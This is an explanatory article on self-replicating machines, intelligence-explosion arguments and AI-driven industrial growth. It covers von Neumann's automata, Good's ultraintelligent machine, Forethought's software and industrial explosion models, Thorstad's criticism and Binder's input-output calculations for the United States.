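# Civilisation copying its own capabilities: automated production, artificial intelligence and where the process could lead

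## What it means to copy a civilisation's capabilities

Every civilisation needs to be able to make things and to work out what to make and how. For most of history both abilities depended on people, whose number and skill determined how fast the work went. Machines now do much of the making, and artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, does a growing share of the thinking. Since the 1860s writers have argued about whether machines could one day build more machines, and design better ones, with little or no human work. Economists, engineers and AI researchers still disagree about that, and they disagree even more about how fast the world would change if machines could.

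Automation means having machines do a task that people did before, and the word covers cases with very different consequences. A lathe, which shapes metal by spinning it against a cutting edge, lets a machinist produce more per hour, but a firm that wants twice the output still needs roughly twice as many machinists. A computer-controlled lathe that runs unattended overnight replaces the machinist, so the firm can expand by buying lathes, though people elsewhere still build them. Self-replication is a system's production of a working copy of itself, including the parts that do the producing. If a factory with lathes, furnaces, robots and a chip plant could build another like itself without staff, it would be self-replicating, and output would no longer depend on the number of machinists.

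The same steps apply to mental work. A spreadsheet helps an accountant work faster, while a program that does the accounts replaces the accountant. When an AI develops a more capable AI, which then develops the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement, though strictly the term applies only when no human takes part.

Industry is closer to self-replication than it looks. In *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of their history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin point out that other machines probably made every component of a phone or a toaster, and that machines also mine the raw materials and carry the goods. Industry as a whole, including the people who work in it, already reproduces itself. It is an open question whether it could do so without them.

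### What machines still need people for

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, was among the first to write about this at length. His letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treated the lever and the pulley as early forms of "mechanical life". He thought machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He expected people to become the machines' domestic animals and to live fairly comfortably, because the machines would still need somebody to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. He also raised the possibility of machines developing their own reproductive organs.

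*Babbage Meets Darwin*, Taylor and Dorin's chapter on the Victorians, describes how Butler improved the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). No single machine has to copy itself, because a complicated machine resembles a city or a society, and machines can reproduce collectively, much as some flowers reproduce only with the help of bees. This is the version that matters for an economy, since a lathe will never make another lathe by itself, but a large enough collection of different machines might make every machine in the collection.

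Butler's list of feeding, repair and reproduction still applies to AI. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, on the same theme as Brazma's *Living Computers* (2024), a book about life as information processing, AI exists only as information in hardware that people build and maintain. To continue without people, it would need robots to repair that hardware, recycle its materials and mine replacements, and the whole system would have to adapt as its surroundings changed. Living things are hard to match, since they maintain themselves and their DNA stores one bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the lifespan of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, as about five to seven years. It adds that replacements depend on a supply chain in which only a few firms can perform each step and much of the knowledge is in workers' heads.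 On those figures, an AI cut off from people would lose most of its hardware within a decade, however intelligent it was, and a failure of the electricity grid would probably stop it much sooner.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra treats the end of this dependence as a milestone. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems joined to mines, factories, chip plants and robots so that they need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep growing their own population. Her test is whether the machines would keep going if a plague killed everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, judged it plausible that AI will pass this test within five to ten years. That forecast is bold, given how much of the list is heavy industry, but the definition is useful whether or not one accepts the date.

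Automated machinery also depends on intelligence. Machines without it can repeat a motion for years, but people still have to decide what to build, notice worn bearings and find another supplier when a shipment doesn't arrive. Progress in only one capability therefore leaves people in the process. If both advance, they could create a feedback loop, a process whose output makes it run faster. Robots would build chip plants, the chips would run more AI, and the AI would design and direct more robots.

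### How a machine could copy itself

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", robots do nearly all the work in the factory that makes them, but only the humans have the written formula for the robots' living material. When the robots revolt, the formula is the only thing the humans have to bargain with. Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, liken it to the robots' DNA.

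According to one argument, the document could not have been enough. A machine needs a complete plan of any machine it builds, so to copy itself it needs a plan of itself. But if that plan is part of the machine, the plan has to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann found the way round this and presented it in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His later lectures and an unfinished manuscript were published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In the manuscript, he represented a machine as a pattern filling a rectangle on a grid of squares, each in one of a fixed number of states. A description of the machine must list the state of every square, plus six numbers for size and position, with a punctuation mark after each entry. A machine of N squares therefore needs a description at least 2N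 + 12 squares long. For a machine of 5,000 squares, that is at least 10,012 squares, so the description cannot fit inside the machine.

His solution keeps the plan outside the machinery that it describes. It has these components:

- A, a constructor. Given a description of any machine, it builds that machine from parts in its surroundings.
- B, a copier. Given any description, it duplicates it.
- C, a controller. It switches A and B on in turn, joins their products together and cuts them loose.
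- φ(X), the description of a machine X, in the form of a chain of parts that works like punched tape.

Give A + B + C the description φ(X) of some machine X. The controller has B copy the description, has A build X from one of the copies, attaches another copy to X, and releases the pair. So far this is unremarkable, since a plan of X went in and X came out. Now let X be A + B + C. The starting point is

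(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and the product is another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The machine has reproduced, plan included.

The method depends on using the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it mark by mark, regardless of what the marks mean. Both steps are necessary, because interpreting alone would produce a machine with no plan, unable to build anything, and copying alone would produce only more plans. Since the copier supplies the offspring's plan, the plan doesn't have to describe itself. It only has to cover A, B and C, which avoids an endless regress of descriptions within descriptions. Von Neumann also showed that the argument is not circular, because A, B and C are fully specified before anyone writes their description, and attaching the description does not alter them.

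Von Neumann had the machine copy itself from a stored description because the description stays the same while it is being read. If the machine inspected itself instead, it would have to prod each part to see how it responds, which would change the state of other parts and so alter the original. He also thought it very likely that direct copying would lead to logical paradoxes of self-reference, though he did not prove it.

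How such a population grows depends on how many copies of the description the copier makes. In the 1949 version, the constructor uses up a copy as it works. If the copier makes two, the constructor uses one, the offspring takes the other, and the parent has none left. Only the newest machine can then reproduce, so each round adds one machine. Arthur Burks, who edited and completed the manuscript, noted that making three copies solves the problem. The parent keeps one, so both machines can reproduce and the number doubles each round.

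If a further machine D is added to the description, the system will make a D each time it copies itself, as one would want from a factory. If a random error changes the part of the description that covers D, the offspring can still reproduce and pass the change on, whereas an error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves it sterile. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He also concluded that machines below a critical size can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become, in his word, "explosive". He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts but admitted that he had no good estimate.

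The proof concerns logic and leaves out most of the engineering. Von Neumann's machine floats in an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and he set aside the question of fuel and energy. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter by Taylor and Dorin, notes that the design also has no means of self-repair. Von Neumann knew how much repair matters. Engineers built the computers of his day to stop at the first error so that a person could find the fault, and he doubted that a living organism that worked this way would last a millisecond.

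Closure is the share of a productive system's own parts, materials, energy and control that it can supply itself. Von Neumann's machine assembles and controls itself but does not produce its own parts or energy, so its closure is partial. Engineers who have since tried to build physical replicators have had to account for the supply of both.

### From copying to improving

A machine that copies itself produces more machines of the same kind. The British statistician I. J. Good considered what would follow if machines also took over design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that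 there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, accelerating rise in capability driven by AI's own work on AI. In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, he added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that writers who quote him often omit.

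Taylor and Dorin find self-designing machines, each generation quicker than the last, in magazine stories by S. Fowler Wright (1929) and John W. Campbell (1932), decades before Good. Good contributed an argument that can be checked step by step. Its weak step is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor manages a further 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good requires, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion also requires that improvements not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Good's argument leaves out construction too, although a better chip design is worth little until people or machines build a plant to make the chip.

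The pattern of growth matters as much as whether growth happens. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given number of machines, starting from one, in three cases. In the linear case, a factory run by people adds one machine a year, and the machines build nothing. In the exponential case, every machine builds one copy of itself a year. In the accelerating case, the machines also improve, so that each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before.

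| Machines | Linear | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 | 15 years | 4 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,024 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 6.5 years |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 years | 20 years | 8.8 years |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g, it equals 0.693 divided by g, which gives 23 years for an economy growing at 3 per cent a year and about one year at 70 per cent. (The fastest steady rate that full reinvestment allows is also named after von Neumann in economics.) In the accelerating case the doubling times shrink, and their sum never exceeds ten years, however many doublings there are. No physical process can follow that formula to the end, so some shortage has to break the pattern before the tenth year. The last two columns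 are similar at first, differing by about five weeks at four machines, which is one reason why it is seldom clear from early data whether a process is accelerating.

Incomplete closure can turn exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose each machine has 1,000 parts and the machines can make 900 of them. Growing from one machine to 1,024 in ten yearly doublings then requires 102,300 parts from outside, about half of them in the final year. If outside suppliers can deliver only 100 parts a year, the population grows by one machine a year, as in the linear column of the table, despite 90 per cent closure.

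People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree widely about where the process leads. Some expect the decisive feedback loop to run through AI research, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. Others look to physical industry, where robots and factories that produce more of themselves without human labour could bring an industrial explosion, in which output doubles much faster than in any past economy. Many economists reply that bottlenecks, the inputs and tasks that nobody can expand quickly, will keep growth close to its ordinary pace. Some writers worry less about speed than about people, who could lose their work, and with it their income and influence, once machines can run without them. Those who want the pace governed argue that governments and companies can still choose how fast to go and where to stop. Those who take the longest view think that machines able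 to build copies of themselves from local materials could carry production into space.

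## The case that AI research will speed itself up

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually begin with AI research, because the AI systems it produces could then do the research themselves. Good treated the design of a better machine as a single activity. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill divide it into three in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI. An AI system can improve through better software, better chips or more chips, and each kind of improvement takes a different length of time.

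### Three loops and three explosions

In the software loop, AI improves the methods and data used to train AI, and the programs that let a trained model use tools or work in steps. Better software makes AI more capable on the same chips, and that AI then makes the next round of improvements. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although smaller adjustments to an existing model are much quicker.

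In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. Existing factories then make better chips. This loop is slower because the factories need many months to install the new technology and print enough new chips to make a difference.

In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

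Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the training data for automating it and watch their own staff at work. In chip research, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI. Earlier loops would keep running as later ones started, so they think three combinations are likely: a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that adds chip research, and a "full-stack" explosion that also adds chip production.

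| Explosion | Work that machines take over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a model (months) | about 50% | 10^12 |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Printing new chips (many months) | about 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus all labour in chip production | Building factories (years) | about 90% | 10^23 |

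The last column gives the possible increase in effective compute. Compute is the processing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI, and effective compute also counts software improvements as if they were extra chips. The percentages are the authors' own rough judgements. They apply only if AI has already taken over the relevant work and no regulation, war or other human obstacle gets in the way, so the overall chance of an explosion is lower.

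The estimates of room to grow are even less certain. For software, the authors suppose that the first AI to match top experts will need about 10^29 operations of training, while a person learns with about 10^24. AI training could then become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, and they guess that a further factor of ten million is possible. The human brain is evidence that the first gain is possible (though evolution did some of the brain's training in advance), but nothing comparable supports the second. If capabilities continue to rise with effective compute as they have so far, the two gains together would produce about four jumps as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

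The kind of explosion also affects who benefits. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single American company. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and builders, so it would involve more countries, including China and the Gulf states.

### A jump in the number of researchers

Once AI could do all AI research, the supply of research labour would suddenly increase, even before any feedback. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the same chips could run a very large number of copies once training ends. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put that number at hundreds of thousands in 2025 and many millions within a few years. By contrast, the top human researchers behind the biggest advances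 may number only in the double digits, Davidson told Transformer for its article *When AI starts writing itself*. The article compares the change to handing the work of a single family to a city the size of New York.

The gain may be smaller than the number of copies suggests. The first AI systems to match experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect that thinking time to fall quickly as software improves. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months with humans doing the research, and they guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

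After the jump, progress could slow down or keep getting faster. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Software keeps improving, but more slowly. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and mathematically an infinite number of them fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the number of researchers.

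### The condition for acceleration

A general rule follows from one number, the returns to research, or r: how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Call efficiency A and cumulative research R, and set both to 1 at the start. Then

A = R^r

If the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, doubling efficiency (A) lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The rate of research is therefore proportional to A.

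Compare two successive doublings of R. Going from 2 to 4 takes twice as much new research as going from 1 to 2. But R is now twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so A, and with it the speed of research, is 2^r times as high. Twice the work at 2^r times the speed takes

2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each is longer. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. The table shows what happens if the first doubling of R takes ten months.

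| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.71 |
| First five doublings (months) | 10, 12.3, 15.2, 18.7, 23.0 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 7.1, 5.0, 3.5, 2.5 |
| Total time for all five | 79 months | 50 months | 28 months |
| Gain in software efficiency | 11 times | 32 times | 181 times |

At r = 1.5 each interval is about 0.707 times as long as the one before, so the intervals add up to 10 / (1 − 0.707), or about 34 months. Whatever the length of the first interval, the formula reaches infinity after about 3.4 times that length. Most of the growth comes at the end. After 33 months efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold, and it would pass Forethought's trillionfold ceiling within the next five weeks.

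The formula is least believable in those final weeks because it assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. But the fifth doubling in the table is already shorter than the three months it takes to train a leading model, and the tenth would last about two weeks. Developers could shorten training as software improved. For example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency would let them train a system in a third of the time with ten times the effective compute. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though they admit the question is open.

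The formula also treats r as constant, but there must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do. Near that limit, more research achieves almost nothing, so r has to fall towards zero. Acceleration ends when r drops below 1, perhaps long before the limit. It could end sooner if researchers needed bigger experiments than the existing chips could handle, or if a company or government decided to stop it.

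### If the software loop fizzles

A value of r below 1 would rule out a software explosion, but progress could still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that r is 0.7 and that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, each about 35 per cent longer than the last, because at this value it takes more than one doubling of research to double efficiency. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in ten months. By their rough comparison, that is similar to the yearly gain in leading systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

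The chip loops could also accelerate research even if the software loop alone did not. Gains in software and chips multiply, so a chip that is twice as fast running a program that is twice as efficient does four times the work. If research is divided between the two in fixed proportions, and we ignore the delays, total research speed depends on the sum of the two returns. Returns of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips would then be enough for acceleration, although neither would be alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop this idea into an economic model in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others. In their model, automation makes explosive growth more likely by offsetting diminishing returns within each field and by increasing how much discoveries in one field help the others.

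Chip production has a further advantage because it depends less on new ideas. Robots that build robots and factories would multiply exponentially for as long as materials lasted, and any improvement in their design would speed up the growth. This is why the estimated chance of acceleration rises from 50 per cent at the top of the table of explosions to 90 per cent at the bottom, even though the delays get longer.

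Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider several scenarios. Software progress might never accelerate by itself, leaving a full-stack explosion that starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and only later reaches doubling times of months. Software might instead improve a thousandfold and then stall until the chip loops caught up. Or it might improve a millionfold or more within months, by which time AI would be capable enough to shorten the delays in chip-making too. They think researchers have neglected the slower scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial build-up.

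MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, go further and argue that rapid technological change does not depend on the software loop. They expect roughly a century of progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if compute stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly than before. Their argument requires a very large number of AI researchers, but no feedback loop. It also assumes that laboratories and factories can keep up with the new ideas, which many economists doubt.

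### Thorstad's criticism

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises arguments that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond people. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and he treats weaker claims about economic growth as a separate matter that deserves serious consideration. But he thinks these arguments assume far too long a period of very rapid growth. Growth often looks explosive for a time and then levels off. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to the accelerating growth of the time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but the population is now a little over 8 billion.

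Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so its defenders need very strong evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip-makers kept to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so they had to increase their effort to match. He argues that replacing the researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, whoever works on them.

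His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process speeds up at most tenfold. His fourth is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes overheating harder to avoid.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

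Thorstad then examines how two philosophers defended the hypothesis. One of them, David Chalmers, proposed that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that Alan Turing's fairly small advantage in intelligence over an average person let him design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement. The example also concerns skill at design, which many people as intelligent as Turing lacked.

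Nick Bostrom had written that the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one of his examples, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He justified the assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that computing power had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. The eighteen-fold rise in chip research shows that effort was far from constant, so Thorstad is plainly right about this part of the history.

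### How defenders reply

Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out acceleration, because the condition derived above already accounts for them. At r = 1.5, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the one before, but progress still accelerates because the research workforce doubles in the meantime.

Thorstad's own example of chips shows that a large fall in research productivity is compatible with an explosion. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. That makes r about 5. Ideas did become much harder to find, but if the chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would still have accelerated. The calculation is crude, since it treats a transistor as a unit of research ability. Defenders also have less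 to prove, because they don't need to show that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, only that r will be above 1 when AI takes over the research. Researchers can try to measure r, although estimates for software so far fall on both sides of 1.

Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to answer. If the ability to do research rises as a chess rating does, by the same amount with each doubling of compute, then Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments fail. Recent defenders avoid the problem by counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI system, even if no copy is cleverer. The dispute is then about whether twice as many copies do twice as much research.

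Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, assume by default that they do. A critic of a draft they posted online objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of one AI are identical. One of the authors replied by imagining a machine that duplicates a talented researcher called Ava. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas of their own, whereas a company that hired more people would eventually run out of candidates as good as her. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be prone to groupthink because they would share all her blind spots.

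The formula can be adjusted to allow for duplicated effort. If doubling the number of copies multiplies research by 2^g, where g is less than 1, each doubling of R takes 2^(1−gr) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if g × r is above 1. At r = 1.5, twice as many copies must do more than about 1.6 times as much research. Progress could therefore still accelerate with moderate duplication of effort, but not with severe duplication. Nobody has yet observed a research organisation made up of millions of copies, so the value of g is largely a guess.

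The mines, factories and power supplies that Thorstad lists would all slow chip production, and Forethought likewise expects a full-stack explosion to start slowly. These bottlenecks matter much less to a software loop that runs on existing chips. If AI could do every task that human AI researchers do, the tenth of the process that cannot be sped up would have to be something other than human labour, such as training runs or experiments. Even if this limited the speed-up to tenfold, ten years of software progress could happen in one.

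Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large an explosion people have in mind. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. According to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme cases are highly improbable, but AI could plausibly improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. Thorstad leaves room for this, writing that falling research productivity may be no great threat to work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Eth and Davidson get a thirtyfold improvement in ten months from a software loop that fizzles, which might well fall within that range.

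## The case that factories will multiply without workers

An industrial explosion would mean building far more of everything, whereas a software explosion would run on chips that already exist. The argument for an industrial explosion starts from the limit on ordinary factories, which is that companies can manufacture more machines but not more workers. A carmaker that opens a second plant needs people to run it. Once everyone who wants a job has one, the new plant has to hire its staff away from other workplaces, where the machines they used then stand idle.

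Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. There is little reason to add more when nobody is free to use them. If factories could make robots that did the work of people, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, which would depend on how quickly machines could produce more machines.

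The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Binder does not think current systems are close to it, but he expects that AGI could handle physical work too. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work when something competent controls them. They are weaker evidence about cost, because people used remote control only where they could not be present, and so could accept slow and expensive equipment.

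Binder expects robots to be cheap because their parts resemble those of a car. A robot that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour would do about $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Both figures are based on human wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. The number of robots also could not double every six weeks, because each new robot needs tools, materials and a building to work in, and these have to be produced too.

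### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how such an explosion might unfold. They expect it to begin before robots can replace people. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise each of them and coordinate whole factories. They estimate that bringing average workers up to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round down to ten.

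The tripling is the weakest of these figures. Top firms may also have better locations or more power to set prices, and AI cannot give those advantages to everyone. Binder uses a more cautious estimate later in his work. A factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average one, and he attributes only a third of such differences to things AI could supply, such as management and skills. Better organisation would then add roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and the total gain would be four- to fivefold instead of tenfold. Even that requires enough machines and materials for twice as many manual workers, though night shifts would help.

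In Davidson and Hadshar's next stage, robots gradually take over the remaining physical work. They don't expect any single robot to copy itself, but a whole set of factories could reproduce collectively, as Butler imagined. The authors estimate how fast this could go in two ways:

- In 2022, American manufacturing produced about half as much value as its physical capital was worth, so at that pace it could replace itself in about two years. Skilled direction by AI might cut this to a year or less.
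- A humanoid robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, would do $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's price assumes that robot-makers can spread the cost of a factory over many years, and putting up new factories at that speed would cost much more. After adjusting for this, and for cheaper design work by AI, the authors again arrive at about a year.

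They put more weight on the manufacturing estimate, although it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high.

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Across the whole economy, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve, and halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which robots can multiply. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years. Davidson and Hadshar warn that this speed-up could fail if some essential kind of machinery did not get cheaper at the same pace, because it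 would then hold back everything else.

Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures from the atomic scale up. Smaller things reproduce faster, as bacteria do compared with animals, so the authors think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Nobody has built machines of this kind that could sustain an economy, but the rest of the argument does not depend on them.

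### How fast an economy can copy itself

Binder calculates the doubling time for a whole economy, including mines, power stations and roads. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single industry.

Suppose machines worth 100 can make new machines worth 70 a year, while machines worth 8 wear out. If all the new machines go into making more, the stock grows at 62 per cent a year and doubles in about 1.1 years (0.693 / 0.62). If four-fifths of the output is consumer goods instead, 14 remains for investment. Of that, 8 replaces worn-out machines, and the stock grows at 6 per cent. The machines are equally productive in both cases, so we can infer little from today's slow growth about how fast machines could multiply if people had a reason to invest more of the output.

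Now suppose that it takes six months to install a new machine. The machines that start work today come from the output of six months ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a rate g, its output then was e^(−0.5g) times what it is now, so

g + 0.08 = 0.70 × e^(−0.5g)

The left side is growth plus wear, and the right side is the new capital that starts work each year as a share of the existing stock. Because g appears on both sides, the equation can be solved by trying values of g until the two sides match. At g = 0.47, the economy six months ago was 79 per cent of its present size, so the new machines that come into use each year equal 55 per cent of the existing stock instead of 70 per cent. Subtracting 8 per cent for wear leaves 47 per cent, which matches g. The doubling time rises from 1.1 years to about 1.5.

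| Installation delay | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 47% | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 39% | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 30% | 2.3 years |

Each extra year of delay reduces growth by less than the one before. In this example, the delay would have to exceed sixty years to bring growth down to 3 per cent a year, about the pace of a healthy economy today. Slow construction alone therefore cannot explain ordinary growth.

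In an economy with more than one industry, growth also depends on the industries' relative sizes. Suppose a steel industry and a machine industry each need $1 of installed machines for every $1 of yearly output. Each $1 of new machines contains 50 cents' worth of steel, and machines don't wear out. To make $100 of machines a year, this economy needs $50 of steel and $150 of installed machines, so it grows at 67 per cent a year. If it made $100 of each product, it would need $200 of installed machines and half its steel would go to waste. It would still add $100 of machines a year, so it would grow at 50 per cent until it put more of its new machines into making machines.

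The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which every industry can grow in step when all output is reinvested. Von Neumann published the model in 1937, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains his proof. He showed that such an economy always has prices at which its interest rate equals its growth rate. If anyone can double their money in a year by building machines, a project that pays out after two years has to return four times what it cost. Delays and long-lasting equipment, which cost little at ordinary interest rates, become very expensive.

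### Binder's calculation for the United States

Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was right to within a couple of percentage points. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder uses the method to ask how fast the American economy could grow if machines did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed the same. He uses the tables for 2017 and divides the economy into 398 industries.

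The calculation uses three large tables, or matrices, each giving dollars of every product per dollar of an industry's yearly output:

- A, the materials and services that the industry uses up, such as the steel in a car and the electricity that runs the plant.
- B, the buildings and equipment that the industry must have in place.
- D, the buildings and equipment it must replace each year because of wear. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 per cent.

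Let x be the list of all 398 outputs. If every industry grows at the rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or new capital. With most combinations of industries, no value of g balances the equation, because some products run short while others pile up. One combination can expand indefinitely without changing its proportions, and it also gives the fastest sustainable growth. Mathematicians call this combination an eigenvector and its growth rate an eigenvalue. In the steel and machines example, the eigenvector is two parts machines to one part steel, and the eigenvalue is 0.67.

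The American economy is far from the mix of industries that would let it grow fastest. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Making robots would take up only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent.

Binder includes the cost of replacing labour by adding robots and computing as two more industries. He assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working almost continuously, does the physical work of about four full-time employees. He also assumes that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on how much computing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of ten thousand.

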